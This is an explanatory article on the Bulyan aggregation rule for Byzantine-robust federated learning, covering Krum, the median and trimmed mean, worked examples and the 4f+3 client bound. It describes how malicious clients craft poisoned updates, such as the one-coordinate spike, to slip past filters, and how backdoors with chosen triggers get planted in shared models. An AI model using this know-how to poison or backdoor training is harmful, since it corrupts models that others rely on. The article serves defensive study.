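# Bulyan: how it filters clients' updates, why it needs at least 4f + 3 clients, and how backdoors get past it

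## What problem was Bulyan designed to solve?

Bulyan is a rule for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may be malicious. In each round of training, every computer sends a server a proposed change to the model, and Bulyan determines how the server merges these proposals. It first picks proposals that are close to the others, then, for each number in them, averages the values closest to the median. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) proposed Bulyan to fix a weakness in an older rule, Krum. An attacker could ruin a model trained with Krum even though Krum's mathematical guarantee still held.

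### Training with a server and many clients

In federated learning, a server holds the model and clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, hold the data. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, list next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition for Siri and fraud detection across several banks among its uses so far. Each client trains the model locally on its own records, without sharing them, and sends the server an update, which is a vector of d numbers, one for each parameter. Older papers use "worker" instead of "client" and often describe machines that split one large dataset between them, but the arithmetic is the same.

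Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the paper that introduced Krum, describe a round of training in three steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all n clients.
2. Each client i draws a sample of its data and computes Vᵢ, an estimate of the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space along which the model's error grows fastest.
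3. The server feeds the n vectors into an aggregation rule F and moves the parameters a small step against the result: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γₜ is the step size or learning rate.

In federated systems, a client usually takes many local steps, then sends the server the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server combines the clients' differences using F and adds the result to the model. In both versions, F is usually the average.

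The server never sees the clients' data, so it can't tell whether a client computed its update honestly. Computer scientists call a participant that may send anything *Byzantine*, a term from a 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A Byzantine client need not be hostile. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware and unreliable connections among the causes, along with coordinated attacks. The letter f stands for the largest number of Byzantine clients the server plans for.

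The Bulyan paper assumes an attacker who controls f clients and can read the server's code, every honest client's data and every message on the network. The attacker cannot alter the server, impersonate an honest client or delay anyone's messages, and so can influence training only through the content of the f updates.

With plain averaging, one such client is enough. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ. Suppose the attacker controls client n and wants the server to end up with some vector U. The attacker sends

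Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the other clients' contributions cancel. For a plain average every weight is 1/n, so the attacker sends n·U minus the sum of the honest updates. If six honest clients each report 1.0 for some parameter and a seventh wants the average to be −10, it reports −76. The server could protect itself by setting λₙ to zero, but for that it would have to know which client is lying.

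How much this matters in practice depends on who the clients are. In Google's newest system, according to Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted training data and protected hardware on the server side computes the gradients, so a phone can't forge a gradient, though it could still upload false data. Hospitals do send updates, and Malkani (2026) notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that a single corrupted institution can push an averaged model arbitrarily far. The risk is greatest where anyone may join. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day public run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter language model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) also accepted unvetted contributors when training the 72-billion-parameter language model described in *Covenant-72B*. They scored updates by how much each one reduced the model's error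 on small batches of data, and rescaled the accepted ones relative to their median length so that no single contributor could dominate the average.

### Wrecking a model and planting a backdoor

An attacker who can steer the updates may have one of two goals. The first is to make the model useless. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and says that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it, because the model gets worse on everything. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calls this kind of attack "not very interesting" because the attacker gains no lasting benefit, and a server that notices the damage can block groups of clients to see which of them caused it.

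The other aim is to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave on inputs containing a trigger the attacker chose but leaves its behaviour on other inputs almost unchanged. The trigger may be a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or something that occurs naturally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of an image classifier that labels every purple car a bird and a phone keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker picked. With natural triggers like these, the attacker doesn't need to alter inputs after training.

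Two numbers describe an attack's outcome. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Backdoor accuracy*, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label. A wrecking attack lowers clean accuracy, which is easy to see in ordinary tests. A good backdoor raises backdoor accuracy but barely changes clean accuracy, so a server that tests only on ordinary inputs will miss it. Against plain averaging, an attacker needs to compromise few participants. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy by compromising eight of them.

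Bulyan was designed to stop attackers from keeping training from reaching a satisfying state. "The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium", the paper that introduced it, measures success by accuracy on the ordinary test set. The paper does not test Bulyan against backdoors, and Bulyan was not designed to stop them.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

The natural alternative to averaging is to pick an update close to all the others, such as the one with the smallest total squared distance to them. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule works against one Byzantine client but fails against two. The first sends a vector so remote that it pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the second sends a vector at that displaced average. Because the average minimises the sum of squared distances, the rule selects the second client's vector.

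Krum closes this loophole by ignoring remote updates. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who made war on the Byzantine empire.) Each update gets a score,

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ,

and the server adopts the single update with the lowest score. The intuition is that honest updates form a cluster, and an update from the middle of a cluster is probably a good one.

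Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3 clients. At that minimum, each update's score is based on its distances to its f + 1 nearest neighbours. At most f − 1 of a malicious update's neighbours can also be malicious, so at least two are honest, and the update cannot get a low score by being close to other malicious updates but far from all the honest ones. Malkani observes that a network of four hospitals is too small for Krum to tolerate even one faulty participant.

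Two other rules, which Yin and colleagues analysed in 2018, handle each coordinate separately instead of using distances between whole vectors.

The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the n values that the clients sent for a given parameter, takes the middle one, and repeats this for every parameter. As long as most clients are honest, the middle value either comes from an honest client or lies between two values that do.

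For each parameter, the *trimmed mean* discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. This is likely to remove any value extreme enough to do damage.

To see the difference from averaging, suppose seven clients each send a value for one parameter, and the server has set f = 2. The five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the two malicious clients both send −40.

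| Rule | Result | Most malicious clients it can allow for among seven |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −10.7 | 0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 3 |

Krum scores each value by summing its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. A value of 1.0 scores 0.02, while a value of −40 scores more than 3,000, even though the other attacker's identical value adds nothing to the total.

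Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) report in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners mostly prefer Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of adopting just one. They also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after Krum was published with its own proof. Their paper shares an author with both the Krum and Bulyan papers.

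### The flaw in Krum

Krum is proven to converge if the honest clients' estimates are accurate enough. The update it picks then points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient, and training settles at a point where the gradient vanishes. El Mhamdi and colleagues did not dispute the proof, but argued that this guarantee is too weak for a neural network, whose error surface has many such points, some of them at parameter values that make a useless model. An attacker could ruin the model by nudging training towards one of those, and the theorem would still hold.

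Such a nudge is possible because models have so many parameters. Suppose two honest clients' updates differ by about δ in each of d parameters because the clients drew different samples of data. The squared distance between the updates is about dδ², so the distance is about δ√d, or 1,000δ for a model with a million parameters. Two updates that agree on every parameter but one, and differ by 1,000δ on that one, are the same distance apart, and Krum's score does not distinguish the two cases.

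The attack exploits exactly this. In each round the attacker waits for the honest updates, computes their average and adds a number γ to one coordinate. The average is a good starting point because it lies nearer to each honest update than the honest updates lie to one another, at a distance of about δ√(d/2). With the added spike, the distance from the malicious vector to an honest one becomes √(γ² + dδ²/2). That remains below the ordinary honest distance of δ√d as long as

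γ < δ√(d/2).

In a network with 80,000 parameters, an attacker can shift its update's entry for one chosen parameter by 200 times the usual disagreement among honest clients, and the update will still be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

Collusion widens the margin, because all f malicious clients send the same vector. In the smallest network that Krum permits, n = 2f + 3, the score of that vector includes f − 1 exact copies at distance zero and only two honest neighbours at a real distance. An honest update pays for f + 1 real distances. Comparing the scores, the malicious vector wins while 2(γ² + dδ²/2) < (f + 1)dδ², which gives

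γ < δ√(fd/2).

The derivation in the paper's appendix models each coordinate as normally distributed. It is explicitly approximate, but it shows how the margin depends on the number of parameters, d, and the number of attackers, f. With 80,000 parameters and 27 attackers, the margin is roughly 1,000δ.

Knowing all the honest updates helps the attacker but may not be necessary. These updates scatter around the true gradient, so an attacker with some data similar to the honest clients' can estimate that gradient and add the spike to the estimate.

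A different measure of distance does not help either. If the server compared updates by their largest difference in any one coordinate, a single spike would stand out, but the attacker could shift every coordinate by slightly less than that difference without increasing the distance. El Mhamdi and colleagues also describe this variant of the attack. Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) note in *Cronus* that Krum filters out vectors that are outliers as a whole, but not outliers in individual coordinates.

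The margin also grows with the square root of d, the number of model parameters. That square root is about 283 for a network of 80,000 parameters and about 268,000 for one the size of Covenant-72B. These figures describe a bound and are not evidence of a successful attack at that scale, but they explain why later theorists looked for rules whose error does not depend on d. They found some, but Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) showed in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* that the versions practical to run lose this property under attack.

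### What the attack did to small networks

El Mhamdi and colleagues tried the attack on two standard image datasets, against Krum and two other rules. The medoid, which they call "GeoMed", picks the submitted update with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the others. Brute searches every group of n − f updates for the most tightly packed one and averages it. For comparison, they also averaged the honest clients' updates alone, with no attack.

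The experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used a network with one hidden layer and about 80,000 parameters. Krum and the medoid each combined updates from 30 honest clients and 27 malicious ones, the most Krum allows among 57. The attack lasted only until epoch 50 (an epoch in this paper is a single round), but both models were still useless at epoch 1,000, after 950 rounds in which every client behaved honestly. This is the paper's best evidence for the point about convergence, because a brief early attack left the parameters in a region that ordinary training did not move them out of.

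The second test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a convolutional network with about a million parameters. There were 21 honest clients and 18 malicious ones, again the most that Krum allows, and the attack continued throughout training. At epoch 1,000, Krum's accuracy was down 33%. The medoid produced no usable model, which fits the appendix's estimate that the attacker's margin against it grows with f rather than √f.

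Brute held up in both tests, but with only six honest clients and five malicious ones. It could hardly have run with many more, because with 57 clients, 27 of them malicious, it would have to examine about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups. At a billion groups per second, a single round would take over five months. Brute wasn't reliably safe even at the small scale of the tests. When the initial learning rate on CIFAR-10 was raised from 0.1 to 0.5, it failed along with the other two.

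The learning rate determines how far one poisoned coordinate moves the model in a round. In a further MNIST experiment, only 9 of the 39 clients were malicious, a little under a quarter. Krum and the medoid still produced ineffective models with an initial learning rate of 1. With a rate of 0.2, both withstood the attack but learned much more slowly. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control almost half the clients to make these methods fail, though the failure does depend on training settings that a cautious operator could change.

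These results date from 2018 and come from networks that were small even then. The honest clients all drew their data from the same pool, and the attacker could read everything. The results show that the flaw is real and can make training fail, but they give little indication of how often an attacker with less access would succeed against a large model.

Rules that treat each coordinate separately are not vulnerable to this attack. A value hundreds of times further out than the rest falls at the end of the sorted list for its parameter, and the trimmed mean discards it. Baruch and colleagues give this as the reason for the trimming in Bulyan, which uses a distance-based rule such as Krum to choose whole updates and then checks every coordinate. The 2018 experiments are good evidence that Krum needed a coordinate-wise check, but they did not test the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean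 on its own, so they don't show whether such a check would have done as well without Krum.

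## How does Bulyan turn many updates into one?

Bulyan filters the clients' updates twice in every round, first as whole vectors and then one parameter at a time. El Mhamdi and colleagues named it after Julian, count of Ceuta, a Byzantine general in north Africa who betrayed the empire.

### The algorithm

The server starts with n updates V₁, …, Vₙ and with f, the number of malicious clients it plans for, where n must be at least 4f + 3. It selects θ = n − 2f of the updates, then averages β = θ − 2f = n − 4f values for each parameter.

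Selection works on whole updates:

1. Put all n updates in a received set R, and start an empty selection set S.
2. Give every update in R its Krum score, s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the |R| − f − 2 updates in R that are nearest to Vᵢ.
3. Move the update with the lowest score from R to S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S holds θ updates, then discard the 2f updates still in R.

Coordinate-wise trimming then handles each parameter k separately:

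5. Find the median of the θ selected values for parameter k. Formally, med[k] is the value m, out of those θ, that minimises Σ |Z[k] − m| over all updates Z in S. If θ is even, this gives one of the two middle values and not the point halfway between them.
6. Let N[k] be the β updates in S whose values for parameter k are nearest to med[k].
7. Set G[k] = (1/β) · Σ X[k], summed over the updates X in N[k].

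The vector G = (G[1], …, G[d]) is the result of the round, and the server uses it to update the model just as it would use a plain average.

The two filters together can discard most of the clients' values. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan with 39 clients and f = 9, so θ was 21 and β was 3. The server discarded 18 whole updates, then averaged three of the remaining 21 values for each parameter. At the smallest permitted number of clients, n = 4f + 3, β is 3 whatever the value of f.

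Bulyan keeps the updates that Krum picks as most trustworthy and excludes the rest. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes Bulyan as running Krum n − 2f − 2 times, "each time discarding the highest-scoring gradient". Taken literally, with 100 clients and f = 10, this would discard 78 updates and leave 22. But the same paper says that n − 2f − 2 updates, here 78, go on to the trimming, which fits only if Bulyan keeps Krum's picks.

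Bulyan also excludes updates from honest clients, so exclusion doesn't show that a client is malicious. The server discards 2f updates in every round, and at most f of them can come from malicious clients, so at least f are honest even when the selection works perfectly.

The set N[k] can differ from one parameter to the next, so the combined update usually doesn't match any single client's update. A client whose update is in the selection set may influence some parameters and not others.

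### What each filter catches

Trimming is meant to stop the spike attack that defeated Krum. Krum may still select the malicious update, but its value for the spiked parameter lies far from the median, so the β values Bulyan keeps for that parameter are honest ones nearer the median.

Selection catches deviations that are small in each parameter but add up. Suppose there are 100 clients with f = 2, and the honest values for each parameter scatter independently around the true one in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. One malicious client sends an update that is 1.5σ too high in every parameter. About 13% of honest values, or roughly a dozen for each parameter, lie further from the true value than that. Trimming removes only four, so on its own it would nearly always keep the malicious value. Selection instead compares whole updates. Two honest updates are a squared distance of about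 2dσ² apart, where d is the number of parameters, while the malicious one is about (1 + 1.5²)dσ² = 3.25dσ² from each honest one. In a model with many parameters these totals hardly vary, so Krum never picks the malicious update, and the server discards it along with three others. An attacker can get through both filters with a smaller shift.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan against the spike attack. In the MNIST test where 9 malicious clients out of 39 were enough to defeat Krum and the medoid, Bulyan reached the same accuracy as an average of the honest updates alone. On CIFAR-10, it was the only one of the three rules that the attack did not affect.

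### Seven clients and one loud attacker

With f = 1, Bulyan needs at least seven clients, which is few enough to follow a whole round by hand. Suppose the model has two parameters. Six honest clients send A (1.0, 1.0), B (1.1, 0.9), C (0.9, 1.1), D (1.2, 1.0), E (0.8, 1.0) and F (1.0, 1.2). The malicious client sends M (1.0, 5.0), whose first value is within the honest clients' range and whose second is far above it.

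Here θ = 5 and β = 3. In the first pass, Krum scores each update on its 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours. The squared distances from A to the other honest updates are 0.02 to B, 0.02 to C, and 0.04 each to D, E and F. The four smallest sum to 0.12, the lowest score of any update, so A goes into the selection set. The server then scores the remaining six updates on three neighbours each and continues in the same way. The table gives every score, with the pick in each pass in bold.

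| Update | Pass 1 (4 neighbours) | Pass 2 (3) | Pass 3 (2) | Pass 4 (1) | Pass 5 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.12** | | | | |
| B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.14 | **0.12** | | | |
| D | 0.24 | 0.20 | **0.10** | | |
| E | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | **0.08** | |
| F | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 |
| M | 61.70 | 45.70 | 30.48 | 14.44 | 0 |

In each of the first four passes, M's score is more than a hundred times that of the update Krum picks. E and F tie in the fourth pass, and the table assumes the server picks E. Only B, F and M remain in the fifth pass. The number of neighbours to count is now 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so every score is zero and the scores no longer distinguish the malicious update from the honest ones. The software's tie-breaking rule determines which of the three joins A, C, D and E.

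The next table shows the trimming for each possibility. It lists the five selected values in order, with bold marking the three that the server averages.

| Fifth pick | First parameter | Result | Second parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8, **0.9, 1.0, 1.1**, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9, **1.0, 1.0, 1.0**, 1.1 | 1.0 |
| F | 0.8, **0.9, 1.0, 1.0**, 1.2 | 0.967 | **1.0, 1.0, 1.0**, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 |
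| M | 0.8, **0.9, 1.0, 1.0**, 1.2 | 0.967 | **1.0, 1.0, 1.0**, 1.1, 5.0 | 1.0 |

If the fifth pick is B, the output is (1.0, 1.0). If it is M, the output is (0.967, 1.0), the same as if the server had picked the honest client F. The median of the second parameter is 1.0 in all three cases, and M's 5.0 is too far from it to be among the three nearest values. The average does include M's value for the first parameter, but that value is an ordinary 1.0. A plain average of all seven updates would have been (1.0, 1.6), compared with (1.0, 1.03) for the six honest ones.

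If the server had taken F instead of E in the fourth pass, it would have faced further ties. The output could have changed by up to 0.1 in a parameter, but the 5.0 would still have dropped out.

When M gets the fifth place, the server discards B and F, which are both honest, and the selection set contains the only malicious client in the network. Only the trimming then protects the result. Trimming is enough here because M's bad value is far from the honest ones, whereas a more careful attacker would keep its value closer to them.

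Bulyan's trimming differs slightly from the ordinary trimmed mean, although both average the same number of values. Bulyan removes the 2f values furthest from the median, even if they are all on the same side, while a trimmed mean removes the same number from each end. From the example's values of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0, Bulyan drops 5.0 and 1.1 and returns 1.0, whereas a trimmed mean would drop 5.0 and one of the 1.0s and return 1.033. The gap is small here, but some papers describe Bulyan with the ordinary trimmed mean. The pseudocode in *SparseFed* (2021) ends with a plain trimmed mean of the selection set, and *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023) describes the same step in words. Two programs called Bulyan may therefore give different results.

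### Using another rule in place of Krum

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to strengthen an existing aggregation rule. They write Bulyan(A) for the version built on a base rule A, which can be any rule with a proof of convergence like Krum's. Their examples are Krum, Brute, the medoid and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

The choice of A affects only the selection step. The server runs A on the updates still in R, finds the update closest to A's output, and moves that update to the selection set. Krum and the medoid always return one of the submitted updates, so the closest update is the output itself. The geometric median is generally a new point between the updates, and Brute returns an average, so with either of these the server has to find the nearest submitted update. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still describes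 Bulyan in these general terms.

In practice, "Bulyan" nearly always means Bulyan built on Krum, the only version that El Mhamdi and colleagues tested. Brute would be impractical as a base for all but small networks, because the server would have to repeat its very large search for every pick. The medoid is a realistic alternative, but there is no evidence in the 2018 paper on whether it selects better or worse than Krum.

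### Selecting with Multi-Krum

Several later papers build Bulyan on Multi-Krum instead of Krum. The name Multi-Krum covers two procedures, and the effect of the substitution depends on which one is meant. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* defines it as running Krum m times without putting the chosen updates back, then averaging the m picks. With m = θ, those picks are Bulyan's selection set, so the substitution changes nothing. In the other procedure, the server scores all the updates once and takes the m with the lowest scores. *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) traces both to the inventors of Krum. The published Krum paper scores the updates once, while its extended version repeats the scoring and has a proof only for the repeated form.

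*Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) uses the single sort. The server takes the m updates with the lowest scores and, for each parameter, averages the m − 2f values nearest the median. Here m can be at most n − 2f − 2, two fewer than the original θ.

The first column of the score table above shows how a single sort would rank the seven clients. If the server took five updates, as in the original Bulyan, it would choose A, C, B, F and one of D and E. Repeated Krum chose D and E ahead of B, because removing A and C took away two of B's close neighbours and left D, whose closest neighbour was B, with the lowest score. The larger difference is that a single sort would not select M. It scores every update on four neighbours, so M keeps its score of 61.70 and comes last, and there is no final pass with empty scores in which M could be selected.

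A server that repeats the scoring can also avoid that empty pass by stopping sooner. Guerraoui and colleagues, like Tijani and colleagues, select n − 2f − 2 updates and average n − 4f − 2 values, so every pass has enough updates left for a valid Krum score. This leaves fewer values to average. At n = 4f + 3 only one remains, so the output for each parameter is the median of the selected values. Tijani and colleagues wanted at least two, so they used 12 clients per round for Bulyan, with f = 2, and 10 for every other rule.

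### Multi-Bulyan

An average of one or three values is noisy because each honest client estimates the gradient from a small sample of data, and the usual way to cancel the errors is to average many estimates. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui object that Krum and Bulyan learn slowly because they use a single client's update per step. Bulyan actually averages n − 4f values for each parameter, so the objection is slightly overstated, but it is fair near the minimum number of clients.

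Their answer is multi-Bulyan. The fuller version, which El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, set out as pseudocode, repeats the scoring but takes two things from every pass:

1. With r updates remaining, the server scores each one on its r − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
2. It records the update with the lowest score, the winner.
3. It also averages the r − f − 2 updates with the lowest scores, including the winner, and stores this average separately.
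4. It removes only the winner and repeats, until it has θ = n − 2f − 2 winners and as many stored averages.
5. For each parameter, it finds the median of the winners' values, then takes the β = θ − 2f stored averages whose values are nearest to that median, and averages those.

The server uses the winners to set the reference point and takes the values that go into the model from the stored averages. With 39 clients and f = 9, there are 19 passes and β is 1, so the server uses just one stored value for each parameter. But that value is an average over 28 updates if it comes from the first pass, and 10 if it comes from the last.

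In the seven-client example, the server makes three passes, and the winners are A, C and D. Their median is 1.0 for both parameters. The first pass stores the average of A, B, C and F, which is (1.0, 1.05), and the third stores the average of B and D, which is (1.15, 0.95). The average from the second pass is never the closest to the median. For the first parameter, the server uses 1.0. For the second, 1.05 and 0.95 are equally close to the median, so it uses one of them. M's update is not part of the result because its score is never low enough for it to be included in a stored average.

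Because of this averaging, the server in multi-Bulyan can only trim a whole stored average, whereas in the original Bulyan it can drop one client's value for one parameter. If a malicious update scores well enough to enter the averages without winning a pass, its spike stays in them, divided by the number of updates in each average.

| Version | How the server selects | Updates selected when n = 39, f = 9 | What it averages for each parameter |
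|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bulyan (El Mhamdi and colleagues) | Krum, scoring again after each pick | 21 | 3 clients' values |
| Shorter selection (Guerraoui and colleagues; Tijani and colleagues) | Krum, scoring again after each pick | 19 | 1 client's value |
| Single-sort Multi-Krum (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui) | One scoring, lowest m kept | up to 19 | 1 client's value, if m = 19 |
| Multi-Bulyan (El-Mhamdi and colleagues) | Krum, scoring again after each pick | 19 winners | 1 stored average of 10 to 28 updates |

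El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that multi-Bulyan progresses at (n − 2f − 2)/n times the speed of plain averaging when every client is honest. That is about half the speed with 39 clients and f = 9, and close to full speed when f is a small fraction of n. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with 11 honest clients and f = 2. Multi-Bulyan came close to the accuracy of plain averaging, while the coordinate-wise median did noticeably worse.

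That experiment included neither an attack nor the original 2018 Bulyan, so it doesn't show how much the stored averages improve on the original, or whether they make poisoning easier. The original may fall short of averaging by less than its critics suggest. When El Mhamdi and colleagues ran it with 39 honest clients and f still set to 9, it came closest to averaging once each client used moderately large samples, 24 images for MNIST and 36 for CIFAR-10. A client can reduce the noise in its own update by using more data, which leaves the server with less need to average across clients.

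Tijani and colleagues instead change what the distances measure. In their Bulyan-Lite, each client constructs artificial inputs that push its model as strongly as possible towards each class, and records the model's average response. For a task with ten classes, this "fingerprint" is a grid of 100 numbers, whereas the largest model they tested had about 4.9 million parameters. The server computes Krum scores from the fingerprints, then trims the selected clients' actual updates as usual. This compression can work because Krum uses only the order of the scores, so the fingerprints need to preserve which clients are closest to each other, not the exact distances. But the clients compute the fingerprints, so a malicious client could send a false one along with a poisoned update, an attack that Tijani and colleagues did not test.

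## Why does Bulyan need more than four clients for every attacker?

Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 clients because each of its two filters needs a little over 2f updates. Krum's last pick is reliable only if Krum still has at least 2f + 3 updates to choose from, and the trimming needs at least 2f + 1 picked updates, including that last one. A server configured for five malicious clients therefore needs at least 23 clients in total, and a server with 100 clients can be configured for at most 24 malicious ones.

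### Where 4f + 3 comes from

Krum scores each update on its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain why it uses this number rather than n − f. An honest client has at least n − f − 1 honest peers. Scoring its update on one fewer neighbour than that leaves out f + 1 other updates, at least one of which must be honest. Any malicious update among the neighbours is no further away than that honest one, so attackers can't raise an honest update's score by much.

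A malicious update far from the honest ones must also score badly, so some of its neighbours must be honest. At most f − 1 neighbours can be malicious, but the proof by El-Mhamdi and colleagues allows for f, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones. The proof divides by this number, so it must be at least 1, which gives Krum's requirement of n ≥ 2f + 3.

Bulyan runs Krum again after every pick, with one update fewer each time. If it makes θ picks in total, the last run chooses from n − θ + 1 updates. For that run to meet Krum's requirement,

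n − θ + 1 ≥ 2f + 3, or θ ≤ n − 2f − 2.

The trimming sets a limit in the other direction. In the worst case, Krum picks all f malicious updates. The server then drops 2f values for each parameter, so it needs at least 2f + 1 picks to have anything left to average. With that many picks at least f + 1 are honest, which is a majority, and the median can't lie beyond the honest values. So

θ ≥ 2f + 1.

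Both conditions can hold only if 2f + 1 ≤ n − 2f − 2, that is, if n ≥ 4f + 3. With the minimum of 4f + 3 clients, Bulyan passes 2f + 1 updates to the trimming step and leaves out the other 2f + 2.

The number of clients Bulyan needs depends on the base rule. Brute needs only 2f + 1 updates, so by the same reasoning Bulyan built on Brute would need 4f + 1 clients. However, El Mhamdi and colleagues require 4f + 3 for every base rule.

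### Two picks too many

The 2018 paper gives the right minimum number of clients for Bulyan built on Krum, but its algorithm selects too many updates. It selects θ = n − 2f of them, one per run of Krum, so the last run chooses from n − (n − 2f) + 1 = 2f + 1 updates, two fewer than Krum needs. Adding clients doesn't help, because n cancels out.

The condition n ≥ 4f + 3 ensures that the server picks at least 2f + 3 updates in total. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that it ensures a quorum of 2f + 3 for every use of the base rule, but the last two runs have only 2f + 2 and 2f + 1 updates left to pick from. Their convergence proof assumes at least 2f + 2 updates in each run, one more than the last run has.

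Suppose all f attackers send the same vector, and Krum has not yet picked any of them. The table shows how the protection disappears.

| Updates left | Neighbours that Krum counts | Honest neighbours in a malicious update's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2f + 3 | f + 1 | 2 |
| 2f + 2 | f | 1 |
| 2f + 1 | f − 1 | 0 |

In the last run, each malicious update has f − 1 identical copies and Krum counts f − 1 neighbours, so its score is zero however far it is from the honest updates. With f = 1, Krum counts no neighbours and every update scores zero, which produced the three-way tie in the seven-client example. With f = 2 or more, honest updates that differ from one another score above zero, so Krum selects a malicious update.

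With f = 2, the smallest network allowed has 11 clients, and the original algorithm makes seven picks. Suppose the model has one parameter, the first four picks are honest, and the seven remaining values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, −40 and −40.

| Run | Updates left | Neighbours counted | Lowest honest score | Score of −40 | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.02 | 3,354 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.02 | 1,673 | 1.0 |
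| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | −40 |

In the sixth run 1.0 and 1.1 tie, but the seventh pick is −40 whichever of them the server takes.

The damage here is small because the selection set holds six honest values and one −40, and the server drops the four values furthest from the median, including −40. Honest updates are a majority of the selection set even if Krum picks every attacker, because the set holds at least 2f + 3 updates and at most f of them are malicious, which leaves at least f + 3 honest ones. The error matters more for the theory, because El Mhamdi and colleagues derive Bulyan's convergence from the claim that Krum's guarantee covers every update in the selection set, and the guarantee does not cover the last two picks.

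The shorter selection that Guerraoui and colleagues use fixes this by stopping two picks earlier. They don't comment on the difference from the original. The last run now always has 2f + 3 updates. The selection set has at least 2f + 1 members, of which at least f + 1 are honest, so honest updates are still the majority, though by a margin of one instead of three. The shorter selection also makes 4f + 3 the exact minimum number of clients, because with one fewer, the number of values to average, n − 4f − 2, would be zero. In the example with 11 clients, the server stops after the fifth run, before the run that would select −40.

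Papers are inconsistent about whether Bulyan selects n − 2f or n − 2f − 2 updates. El-Mhamdi and colleagues set θ = n − 2f − 2 in their pseudocode for multi-Bulyan, but the proof that follows uses n − 2f iterations. The pseudocode's loop also runs from 0 to θ inclusive, which taken literally is one pass too many. In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues describe a framework that adds Multi-Krum and Bulyan to the machine-learning library TensorFlow. They claim Bulyan's stronger guarantee only when Multi-Krum selects at most n − 2f − 2 updates, yet they estimate its running time from n − 2f executions. Anyone comparing two implementations has to check how many updates each one selects.

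### The share of the result that attackers could supply

Filtering shrinks the pool, so the malicious updates make up a growing share of it if they remain. The next table gives the worst case at each stage, in which Krum picks all f malicious updates and trimming keeps as many of their values as possible. The second number in each cell is the pool size, which is n for the updates received, θ for those selected, and β for the values averaged. "Shorter" means the version with two fewer picks.

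| n, f | Received | Selected (original) | Averaged (original) | Selected (shorter) | Averaged (shorter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 23, 5 | 5 of 23 (22%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 5 of 11 (45%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 25, 5 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| 51, 12 | 12 of 51 (24%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

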